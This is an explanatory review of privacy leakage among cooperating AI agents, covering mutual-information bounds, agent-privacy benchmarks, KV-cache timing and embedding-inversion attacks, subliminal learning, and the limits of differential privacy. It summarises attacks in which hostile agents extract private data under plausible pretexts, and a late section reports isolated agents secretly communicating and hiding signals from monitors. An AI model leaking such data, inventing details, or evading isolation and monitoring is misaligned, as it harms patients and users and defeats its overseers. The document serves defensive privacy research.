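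Reasoning about aims blocked far more attacks, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's and Gemini's scores on harmless requests by 12 or 13 points. Voting together avoided that drop. Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence blocked the sensitive request in a matched pair and allowed the harmless one. The best result was 62% of pairs, for Gemini with voting together.

The researchers gave the attacker, always Qwen3-32B, a correct plan listing whom to ask and for what, so it didn't have to work out how to combine the tables. They describe the result as an approximate upper bound on leakage, and an attacker without the plan would probably succeed less often against plain reasoning. But the fixed plan may also make the defences look stronger than they are, because it doesn't cover what an attacker could do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question or looking for the same fact elsewhere.

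The defenders also had help, because their prompts described the exact combination of facts that would be dangerous. A real clinic can't list every set of facts that points to depression. Even with this description and the history of questions, Qwen3-32B blocked only 30% of attacks using plain reasoning, while GPT-5 blocked 92%. Qwen3-32B seems to have needed an explicit instruction to consider what the questioner was after.

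To vote together, the defenders have to show one another what the questioner asked and what they answered. That is reasonable inside one company, but among the clinic, the hospital and the insurer it would create a new way for information to leak. For example, the insurer would see a question to the clinic about a patient's antidepressants.

### Does leakage double at every step?

Patil and colleagues measured how often combinations succeed, but did not establish a limit on how much a group can leak. Asif and Amiri's *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives such a limit for agents that work in a chain, each passing its output to the next.

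The paper measures leakage by mutual information, written I(O; S), which is the average amount an observer learns about a secret S from seeing an output O. If S is the result of a fair coin flip, an output that fully reveals it leaks one bit. Agent *i* holds a secret S_i, receives the previous agent's output O_(i−1) and some public material, and then produces its own output O_i. The secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets can affect later agents only through the outputs passed down the chain.

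Suppose each agent's output reveals at most ε_i about its own secret, so that I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i. Here ε_i is a limit on mutual information and not the DP parameter. For a chain of *N* agents, Asif and Amiri prove that

I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(*N*−*i*) ε_i.

The final output's combined leakage about all the secrets is therefore at most a weighted sum whose weights double with each step back up the chain. They conclude that leakage grows exponentially with the number of agents and that the earliest agents matter most.

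The bound is valid, but a shorter calculation, which the paper does not include, gives a much smaller one under the same assumptions. It begins by splitting the total leakage into two parts:

I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S_1, …, S_(N−1) | S_N).

1. The first part is the last agent's leakage about its own secret, which is at most ε_N.
2. The second part is the leakage about all the earlier secrets, to someone who already knows S_N. Everything the last agent knows about those secrets came from O_(N−1), and processing a message can't add information about where it came from. Because S_N is independent of the earlier secrets, knowing it doesn't help either. The second part is therefore at most I(O_(N−1); S_1, …, S_(N−1)).
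3. This is the original quantity for a chain that is one agent shorter, so the same steps apply again until only the first agent is left.

The result is the plain sum:

I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_N.

Asif and Amiri's proof already contains the inequality in step 2, as part of a lemma. Their bound is larger because they count the upstream leakage twice at every stage, once as leakage about the earlier secrets and again as part of the limit on the current agent's contribution.

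| Agents, each limited to 0.1 bits | Published bound | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 5 | 3.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 102.3 bits | 1.0 bits |

No general bound on the group's leakage can be smaller than the sum of the individual agents' leakages. Suppose each of five agents flips a fair coin, reveals the result with probability 0.1, and forwards everything it received. Each agent leaks 0.1 bits, and the final output leaks exactly the sum, 0.5 bits.

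The theorem therefore doesn't establish exponential growth, which its own assumptions rule out. Early agents aren't especially dangerous either, because the final output can't contain more about S_1 than the first agent's output did, however many agents come later.

A limit on mutual information is also weaker protection than it may appear, because mutual information is an average. If 1% of patients have a certain condition, learning whether a given patient has it carries only about 0.08 bits on average, since the answer is nearly always no. An agent with a limit of 0.1 bits could therefore disclose the condition every time. DP would not allow this at any small ε, because it limits how much each possible output can shift the odds.

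### What the experiments measured

Asif and Amiri also tested chains of two to five agents built from small open models. With LLaMA-7B on medical exam questions, measured leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They present this as evidence of the growth described in their theorem.

But the reported figure is the average of the agents' local leakages, I(O_i; S_i), whereas the theorem bounds how much the whole group leaks through the final output, given those local leakages. In the experiment, the local leakages themselves went up, so agents in longer chains revealed more about their own secrets on average. That may be a real problem, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

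The secrets in the medical and financial tests were internal details of the agents, not patients' records. They included numerical representations of the agents' private prompts and indicators of their policies.

The training method in the same paper is more useful than the theorem. During training, a small extra network called a critic looks at pairs of outputs and secrets and learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The better it does, the more the outputs must reveal. The agents' training then penalises them for outputs that make the critic's job easy, while still rewarding correct answers. These are the results for LLaMA-7B on the medical questions:

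| Agents | Training | Average local leakage | Attacks that failed | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | With the penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | With the penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty removed most of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by six points. A low leakage estimate can also result from a critic too weak to detect leakage, so the drop in successful attacks is better evidence. Results were weaker on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether agents share personal information appropriately. With four agents, the penalty cut the attack success rate from 73% to 34% for Qwen-2B, and from 75% to 45% for LLaMA-3B.

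The method gives no guarantee for any particular message, and it requires access to every agent's weights. A single company could train its own chain of agents this way, but the clinic, the hospital and the insurer would have to train their agents together. None could use a commercial model whose weights it can't change.

More recent measurements suggest that larger groups mainly change who receives the information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 scenarios without an attacker, using groups of two to ten agents in several arrangements. Protected information appeared somewhere in about 61% to 63% of cases, whatever the arrangement. The share that reached an agent added by the larger arrangement rose from 0% in the two-agent group, which has no added agents, to as much as 52%. The nearly constant overall rate is hard to reconcile with leakage that doubles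 at each step. Leakage varied far more between software frameworks, by a factor of 150.

### When the sender and the recipient share something

Simply adding the agents' guarantees relies on the chain assumption, but real agents often have other connections. Suppose the first and third agents in a chain share a secret key K, a random bit. To pass on X, a bit recording whether the patient is being treated for depression, the first agent sends X ⊕ K. The second agent forwards this to the third, which uses K to recover X and writes X in the final output.

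The first agent's message carries zero bits about X, the second agent has no secret, and the final output reveals nothing about K. The local leakages therefore add up to zero, yet the final output discloses X completely. The proof fails because the message is no longer the only connection between the agents; the key is a second one.

Mutual information can describe this correctly if it takes account of what the recipient knows. If M is the message X ⊕ K, and X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

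I(M; X) = 0 bits, but I(M; X | K) = 1 bit.

The first figure is the leakage to a stranger, and the second is the leakage to someone who has the key.

Agents share documents far more often than secret keys, and a document can also be used to decode a message. The blank questionnaire is one example. Another is a list of internal codes, which lets a reader see that "hold, reason 17" refers to a patient's mental health. The coded token in Vaughan and Vaughan's prototype is designed to work this way. It means nothing to an outsider, but the insurer can look it up in its own table.

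A recipient's knowledge also changes over time. A test on the day the clinic sends its messages would find no leak, but if the insurer stores them and obtains the list of codes next year, it can read them all.

Even when the chain assumption holds, the theorem covers only an observer who sees the final output and nothing else. The exclusive-or example with R and X is a chain of two agents, so it fits the theorem's assumptions. The theorem gives a leakage of zero, which is correct for someone who reads only the second message but not for the insurer, who received both.

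### What a guarantee for the group requires

A guarantee for the group has to cover everything a recipient can put together. Let V be all the messages a recipient has seen, along with its keys, shared documents and other knowledge. If several recipients might pool what they know, V includes all of it. Let *x* and *x*′ be two situations that differ in the protected fact and in every record that would differ as a result. The requirement is then

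Pr[V ∈ S | *x*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S | *x*′] + δ

for every set S of possible views, and also with *x* and *x*′ swapped. This is ordinary DP applied to the whole group at once, with the fact itself as the protected unit instead of one organisation's record of it.

To keep ε small, someone has to track privacy loss across all the agents in a single account. Suppose a research agent questions the clinic, the hospital and the insurer, and each gives ten answers at ε = 0.2. Each organisation records a total of 2, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of 7.4. For a patient whose depression appears in all three sets of records, the combined bound is 6, which allows a factor of about 400. None of the three can see this from its own account. A shared account would solve the problem, but whoever kept it would learn which organisations hold records on the same patient, and that can be sensitive in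 itself.

The account is valid only if the agents draw their noise independently and no recipient can learn or predict it. Even then, privacy loss can grow faster than the number of messages. Anshumaan and colleagues show this for numerical values such as a blood sugar reading, where their ε applies to one small step on a scale. A score calculated from the reading and sent with its own noise can cause far more privacy loss than the reading itself, because one step in the reading may move the score by many steps. For common medical formulas, they found that the loss could exceed 100 times the nominal ε.

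Their system RootGuard adds noise to each basic value only once, so its messages also share randomness. This is safe because RootGuard doesn't use the true value again in any later message. In the exclusive-or example, by contrast, the billing agent used the shared coin flip together with the true X. The remedy is simple when a single agent holds the reading, but if the clinic and the hospital have each measured the same patient's blood sugar, they would first have to agree on one noisy value.

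Removing a fact before any agent reads it makes the privacy accounting unnecessary. As with a single agent, ε is then 0 for that fact, provided every clue to it is also missing from all the agents' inputs. This holds even if the agents share coin flips, keys and documents. The exclusive-or scheme doesn't work here because it needs at least one agent that can read X.

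## What still leaks between cooperating agents?

Most of the leakage researchers have measured between agents happens in ordinary messages and shared memory, where agents pass on more than the recipient needs. Information also escapes through servers that several users share, through the numbers a model computes while processing its input, and through training on another model's output. Differential privacy (DP) and federated learning (FL) protect against little of this leakage.

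### Messages and memory inside one system

AgentLeak measures how often agents hand each other data that the task doesn't require. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, half of them without an attacker. The agents in a typical scenario hold 29 private fields and need three. Two experts in each domain decided which fields were needed. Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates work to a second agent. This gave 4,979 usable runs.

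| Where unneeded data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory of two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between two agents | 68.8% |

Splitting the work meant that the final output leaked less, but more data was exposed overall. In 41.7% of runs, the final output contained no leak, but a message or the shared memory contained something it shouldn't have. That figure is a share of all runs, although the paper calls it the share of violations that a check of final outputs would miss. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such a check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

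Tools and logs did no better in a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unneeded data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs leaked even more often because they recorded the agents' reasoning about data the agents then decided not to send.

AgentLeak uses a strict definition of a leak. If the clinic's scheduling agent sends a diagnosis to the billing agent, that counts as a leak even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this definition because privacy law limits internal sharing too, and because an attacker who compromises one agent gets whatever the others sent it. They don't claim that every such message is a breach. The 68.8% therefore measures carelessness, and the rate at which data reached someone with no right to it would be lower.

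A run counts as a leak even if it reveals only one forbidden field. With 26 such fields, a 4.4% chance of leaking each one would produce a leak in 69% of runs if the fields leaked independently. Benchmarks that report the share of facts leaked will therefore show much lower numbers for similar behaviour.

In the paper's main experiment, attacks made no visible difference to how often messages leaked. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest attackers. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attackers, the rates were only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but it more likely comes from differences between the two sets of tasks.

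The choice of model mattered much more. Messages leaked in 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large, 76.8% with GPT-4o and 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's final outputs leaked in only 3.3% of runs, and some of those leaks may not be real, because the detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages in testing. All five models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times.

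### Results on models from 2026

Newer models are more careful but still leak. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 workplace scenarios in which several employees share one system of agents. The tasks include assigning jobs and planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Each fact has labels showing whether the task needs it and which employees may see it. Every task can be completed without revealing anything private, and the agents had firm instructions to protect privacy.

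The table covers five of the models in a setup where each employee has an agent and the agents message one another directly. A fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts.

| Model | Unneeded facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
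| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |

Some of these leaks are debatable, because human reviewers disagreed with about 19% of the labels for who may see a fact. That is higher than the leak rates of the four newest models in the table. Separating the agents also made it harder to gather the facts they needed. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of those facts when one agent could see everything, but 67.5% when it had to ask other agents.

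The type of fact made the largest difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested as a single agent, passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it did need. The clinic's agent would probably not mention a patient's divorce to the hospital. It might well write that the patient can't come on Tuesdays because she sees her therapist then, when the hospital only needs to know that she is unavailable on Tuesdays.

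Shared memory reduced oversharing in messages but exposed restricted facts through the memory itself. When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents both private and shared memory, the share of unneeded facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instructions, partly because the agents sent fewer messages. But the agents also wrote facts into a store that everyone's agent could read, and the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

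*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents that work with email, documents and calendars. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check. Across 936 tasks, the leak rate ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are high even compared with AgentLeak's, because each task had only about three protected facts.

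Guo and colleagues deliberately reworded the instructions to make oversharing tempting, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand without other documents, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Agents leaked 17.1% of credit card numbers and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences. Models have apparently learned to protect data that looks sensitive in any setting, but are much worse at protecting data that is sensitive only when shared with particular recipients.

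### Agents with different owners

The agents in AgentLeak and PiSAs belong to one system, whereas the clinic, the hospital and the insurer each have their own. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation between two owners' agents in 100 scenarios. In the paper's example, a logistics company looks for a retail partner but may not reveal its existing contracts. Each company's agent has a private memory and written rules about what it must not disclose. The two agents have 20 turns to produce a shared result, such as a schedule.

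The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agents met every requirement, averaged over four partner models.

| Model that starts the conversation | Task done, no privacy rules | Task done, with privacy rules | Privacy rules kept | Task done and rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |
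| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules substantially impair cooperation. Their results support this for the two stronger models, which completed about ten percentage points fewer tasks under the rules. The two weaker models completed slightly more tasks, although all four scored lower on a measure that gives partial credit.

The last column shows whether the models succeeded by breaking the rules. GPT-5.1 followed the rules in 76% of the tasks it completed, about the same as its overall rate of 74%, so there is no sign that it sacrificed privacy to complete tasks. Qwen3 followed them in only 40% of the tasks it completed. But one of the figures behind Qwen3's average must be wrong. With GPT-5.1 as its partner, Qwen3 reportedly completed 64 of 100 tasks and followed the rules in 71. It must therefore have done both in at least 35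 tasks, but the paper gives 30.

About three-quarters of the worst violations came in an agent's first three messages, before the other side had much chance to ask for anything. In about 35% of the cases that Park and colleagues sampled, an agent was so vague that the work stalled. Invented details caused 41% of the sampled task failures. A clinic's agent that isn't allowed to disclose a test result might make one up, and an insurer would have no reason to doubt it.

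Agents were also better at withholding a value than at disguising it. Their privacy scores were 0.25 to 0.37 out of 1 when the rules required them to replace an exact figure or identifier with something less specific, and 0.58 to 0.69 when the rules put part of the data off limits.

### Counterparts that press for information

In a negotiation, even a well-meaning counterpart has reasons to ask for more information. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations among three to seven agents in which the private facts bear directly on the outcome. In one, a public official wants a quick agreement on renewable energy because of a planned data centre that a confidentiality agreement forbids mentioning. GPT-5, playing the official, told another party that a large project was coming.

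The researchers ran two versions of each negotiation. In one, the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for disclosing them.

| Model | Private facts leaked, no warning | Private facts leaked despite warning | Fully disclosed despite warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
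| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-5's leak rate despite a warning is 35.1% in the paper's summary but 25.0% in its detailed results. Most of the leaks were hints. To detect them, Juneja and colleagues gave a language model the secret and asked whether a reader could infer it from the conversation. Because the model was given the secret, it may have rated faint hints as more revealing than they would be to a counterpart without it. Even so, for every model in the table, a warning prevented fewer than a third of the leaks.

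In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), the counterpart is hostile. A personal assistant with access to its user's emails, finances and medical history plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a company's agent. The company's agent makes 611 attempts to extract private data, each with a plausible excuse. For example, it might ask about a couple's retirement plans, saying this would help it find a suitable house.

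On the travel tasks, the attacks worked 28% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% of the time against GPT-5. The paper's headline range of 37% to 88% appears to combine the lowest rate across all three kinds of task with the highest rate for travel alone. In the insurance tasks, the results for Claude Sonnet 4 depended on how closely the data related to the request:

| Kind of data requested | Attacks that worked |
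|---|---|
| Relevant, but needed only in general terms | 94% |
| Relevant, but not needed | 83% |
| Unrelated to insurance | 58% |

These attacks are hard to refuse because the other agent may have a legitimate need for some of the information. In the first row, an insurer may need to know roughly what a customer's possessions are worth, but the assistant sends the itemised list. Health data was especially exposed, with 96% of attempts succeeding in insurance compared with 50% in house-buying.

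Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5 completed 97% of the travel plan and leaked the most, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95% and leaked about as often as o3-mini, which completed 76%. The assistants also couldn't check whether the company really required what it asked for, whereas a real clinic could look up the insurer's requirements in its published policy.

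Longer conversations give the other agent more chances to learn private facts. *Loose Lips* tested pairs of agents discussing everyday matters, such as a tenancy or a medical consultation, in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. Leakage rose by up to a factor of three between one turn and six. After six turns, the models had disclosed between 0.8% and 4.7% of the facts they should have withheld. Each person's profile contained 147 facts on average, so the upper figure could mean several private facts per conversation. The model that leaked least also shared only a quarter of what the task required. The models were all small or older open ones, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

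### What DP and FL would do about messages and memory

Neither differentially private training nor federated learning guarantees protection against any of these leaks, because the private facts were in the agents' contexts, not their training data.

DP inference does apply to messages. It could let an agent share the free Tuesdays while hiding the therapist, if someone marks the therapist as private and leaves the Tuesdays unmarked. It fits the first row of the ConVerse table less well, because the insurer needs an approximate value. A program would have to compute that value and treat only the remaining detail as private. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest DP for messages between agents as future work, and list as open problems how to choose the privacy budget and how privacy losses combine.

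Data needs protection before it enters shared memory. If the memory holds the original text, every agent with access can read it, even if noise is added to later messages. Applying differential privacy to each agent separately also wouldn't stop leaks that come from combining information across agents when they share randomness or background knowledge.

### Shared servers

Two agents that never exchange a message can still leak information if they run on the same server. A language model computes numbers called keys and values for each token in its context, and uses them to write later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so when two requests begin with the same words, the server can compute the numbers for that opening once and reuse them. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* describes this reuse.

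A server starts replying sooner when it can reuse cached work, so if customers share a cache, the response time of one customer's request depends on what others have recently sent. Suppose every request for approval begins with the same form, followed by the patient's diagnosis. If a stranger submits the form with "depression" filled in and gets an unusually quick reply, that is evidence that somebody else submitted the same words.

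Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, showed that a user with no special access could rebuild other people's prompts this way. Their attack relied on the order in which the server answered requests, which is related to response time. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, prioritized requests that could reuse more of the cache. When the attacker knew the form a victim was using, the attack recovered all or part of the victim's entries 99% of the time. Without any background knowledge, the success rate was 95%. Learning a person's gender, age, weight and height took only 60 requests.

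Wu and colleagues ran these tests on their own server, with one graphics processor and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The attack's success depends on how much memory the server has and how busy it is, since new requests push old text out of the cache. A large commercial service might be harder to attack. But *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) tested commercial services from the outside and found signs that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI each used some form of shared cache.

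Providers have since restricted cache sharing. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic, and ByteDance had acknowledged it by the time they published. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), version 0.9 of vLLM, another program for running models, added an optional field that keeps caches separate. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that a customer's cache for Claude models can be used by only one project. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, an unofficial guide, lists caches as separate for each workspace on Anthropic's own service and for each organisation on Amazon's.

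These boundaries separate paying customers, who are not always the parties with secrets. If a software company runs agents for both the clinic and the insurer inside one project, those agents may still share a cache unless the company separates them itself.

DP training and FL don't affect this leak. DP inference doesn't stop it either, because it limits which words the agent is likely to write but not how quickly the server answers. For example, DP-Fusion has to read the private version of a document to blend it with the public one, so the private text may still enter the cache.

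### Numbers instead of text

Agents sometimes store or exchange information as numbers rather than words. Many shared memories keep an embedding of each note, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that agents can search by topic. Some experimental systems let one agent pass the attention keys and values it has computed from a text to another, so the second agent doesn't have to read the text again. People can't read these numbers directly, so an organisation might mistakenly treat them as anonymous.

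Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. Their program guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the real one, corrects the guess and repeats. Gradient inversion uses much the same idea on model updates. Exact recovery was far rarer for longer passages, and the attacker needs access to the model that produced the embeddings. Agents that share a memory usually have this access, because they all use the same embedding model to search it.

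Keys and values reveal even more, since the model computes a separate set for each token. Wu and colleagues put their size at roughly one megabyte per token, while the token itself takes a few bytes. Attackers who obtain the cached keys and values can rebuild the user's text, as Bell did from the hidden states of GPT-2.

Neither DP training nor FL protects these numbers, because they come from the context. Secure aggregation wouldn't help either, because it reveals only a sum and the insurer's agent needs one particular patient's numbers. Adding noise to the numbers would be a form of DP inference, but it did poorly in Bell's tests. For now, it is safest to assume that an agent that sends its internal numbers has also revealed the text.

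### Traits passed on through training data

A model can also pass a trait to another model through training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" on the lists. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

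The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Students built on a different base model generally didn't pick up the trait, and just putting the lists in a model's context didn't pass it on either. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains this condition, and a simplified version follows.

1. Let teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*, which gives it the trait.
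2. On some input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the output. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*.
3. The student takes one training step to imitate that output. For squared error with step size η, its weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*Jd*.
4. The overlap between the two changes is *d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative.

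The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is about numbers and the trait is about owls. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix *J* is different, so the last expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

Cooperating agents may well meet this condition, because many organisations build on the same few base models. If the clinic fine-tunes a model and the insurer trains a copy of the same base model on that model's outputs, the insurer's copy could pick up some of the clinic's changes. However, the experiments showed the transfer of preferences and general behaviour, not of facts about individuals.

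DP training does help protect individual patients' records here. If the clinic trained the teacher with DP, the guarantee for each patient's record extends to everything the teacher writes and to any student that learns from it, because post-processing can't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover a trait that the teacher learned from thousands of records. Training the student with DP has the same limit, because the trait is spread over thousands of examples.

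Federated learning doesn't protect against this leak, and it creates the condition this leak requires, because all participants start each round from the same weights. Differentially private inference could limit what the teacher's outputs reveal about a private document in its context, but not what they reveal about its weights.

### Channels that nobody approved

Agents may also hide signals in messages that look harmless to a monitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another. DP training and FL do not limit such communication. DP inference would limit what a hidden signal could reveal about the protected text, but only if every message, including those on channels the operator doesn't know about, passed through the program that enforces the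 limit.

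## Why is this harder than protecting training data?

A clinic can train a model on a patient's record and later have an agent open the same record to arrange treatment. Differential privacy (DP) can protect the record well during training but does much less to protect it in the agent's messages. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, this is because DP was designed for stored data and single releases, whereas an agent works with live data over many steps.

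| | Training a shared model | Agents working together |
|---|---|---|
| People behind each output | Thousands or millions | Often one |
| Who may see the output | The same for everyone | Depends on the recipient and the purpose |
| Duration | A planned number of steps | As long as the parties deal with each other |
| Who chooses the questions | The trainer, in advance | The other agent, after seeing earlier answers |
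| What DP protects | A record or a user, fixed in advance | Facts scattered over notes, messages and tool results |

### Fewer people to share the noise

DP hides one person among many, so it needs many people. Suppose each of *n* agents holds one patient's pain score, from 0 to 100, and a trusted program publishes the average. Changing one score moves the average by at most 100/*n*. The program adds Laplace noise whose scale is that largest change divided by ε, or 100/(*n*ε). The scale is also the average size of the error. With ε = 1:

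| Agents | Noise scale | Chance of an error above 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Practically zero |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 2 | 50 | 82% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |

The answer is almost exact with a thousand agents but close to useless with two. Training resembles the thousand-agent case because each step averages over a large batch of examples.

By contrast, the clinic's agent writes to the insurer about only one patient. Benthall and Cummings (2024) point out in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* that local DP is the ordinary definition with *n* = 1. The accuracy bound for single facts applies to the agent's message whatever method it uses.

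### Who may know what

A patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The definition of DP doesn't distinguish between these recipients, because it has no term for who receives the output or why. A clinic could set a different ε for each recipient, but it would need some basis other than DP for choosing the values.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, explains why a disclosure is acceptable in one setting and not in another. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the theory's five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes. Changing any one of them can change whether a disclosure is acceptable. In an example from Benthall and Cummings, a family doctor may send a patient's record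 to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral. That rule doesn't cover sending the record to the patient's employer.

Under contextual integrity, withholding information can also be a violation. Benthall and Cummings note that privacy in this sense would fail if patients were unable to tell their doctors about their health. A smaller ε is therefore not always better for the patient. An agent that sent every insurer the same blank message would satisfy DP with ε = 0, but its patients would never get their operations approved.

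Brown and colleagues argue that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals secrets to the right people in the right contexts, and that DP can't guarantee this. DP was never meant to decide who may know what, so someone has to decide that before DP can help. Benthall and Cummings describe DP as "purposefully agnostic" to social norms, which makes it usable in any setting. They propose combining DP with these norms, so that a rule about who may receive a diagnosis could also specify how much noise the sender must add.

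*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) shows how the two can work together. In its example, a hospital researcher asks how many patients reported worse symptoms after starting a new HIV drug. A researcher with an approved study may ask this, but a budget analyst may not. Even the researcher should get only a noisy count, since an exact one could reveal whether a particular patient is in the group. The system converts medical notes into a database and uses a language model to translate written privacy rules into database queries, which people can inspect before they are used.

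The translation is the weak point, because the formal guarantee holds only if it is right, and current models scored up to 89% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken records. The noise is also useful only when the answer is a count. If a rule lets the insurer see a patient's X-ray results, the system can release them exactly, and the patient's privacy then depends entirely on the rule.

### A budget that runs out

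A trainer knows roughly how many steps a training run will take and can choose the noise to fit a total ε. Querying the finished model doesn't add to that total, but every message an agent writes from the patient's record is a new release that adds to the record's own total.

DP-MemView, which gives an agent privately chosen "views" of its memory, shows how quickly a privacy budget can run out. With a total budget of ε = 2, each choice used 0.67, so the budget allowed only three, but the protected attribute mattered in eight turns of the 16-turn test conversations. When Kim and colleagues removed the limit, the privacy loss reached 5.33, and a classifier's score at telling two users' memories apart rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.60.

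*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) gives a sample budget for an agent that improves its own prompt from a user's history:

| Step | Cost in ε |
|---|---|
| Writing four candidate prompts, with up to 32 private calls at 0.025 each | 0.80 |
| Choosing the best candidate | 0.30 |
| Reading the memory twice, at 0.25 each | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.60 |

Every retry and failed attempt counts as a call, and once the calls run out, the agent fills any gaps with a public default prompt. In the example, each time the agent reads the memory, it chooses whether to recommend an early or a late daytime appointment. If the right choice depends on the protected fact, the accuracy bound limits a read at ε = 0.25 to being right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The whole budget covers one round of self-improvement and two of these recommendations.

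*PlanTwin* (2026) tests a different kind of budget, a cap on how much an agent may disclose about each object it handles. Over a session of 58 tasks, the agent used up these budgets in all ten areas of work. The average quality of its plans fell only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767. But in coding, where tasks kept returning to the same objects, quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The coding result is probably the better guide for a clinic, whose agent opens the same patient's record repeatedly.

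Resetting the budget keeps the agent useful but weakens the privacy guarantee. If the clinic allows ε = 2 a month, the bound for a year is 24, which lets the odds shift by a factor of about 26 billion. A reset makes sense for information that expires, such as a patient's free times next week, but not for a lasting fact such as a history of depression, because the insurer can keep every message it receives.

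Reusing one noisy answer, as RootGuard does for lab values, avoids the added privacy loss from answering the same question repeatedly. This works only while the underlying value stays the same, so a patient's daily blood sugar readings would each need new noise.

### A counterpart that chooses its questions

Another agent can base each question on earlier replies, and it can slip instructions into its messages. DP handles these adaptive questions better than one might expect, because its composition rules and the proof behind DP-MemView both allow for them.

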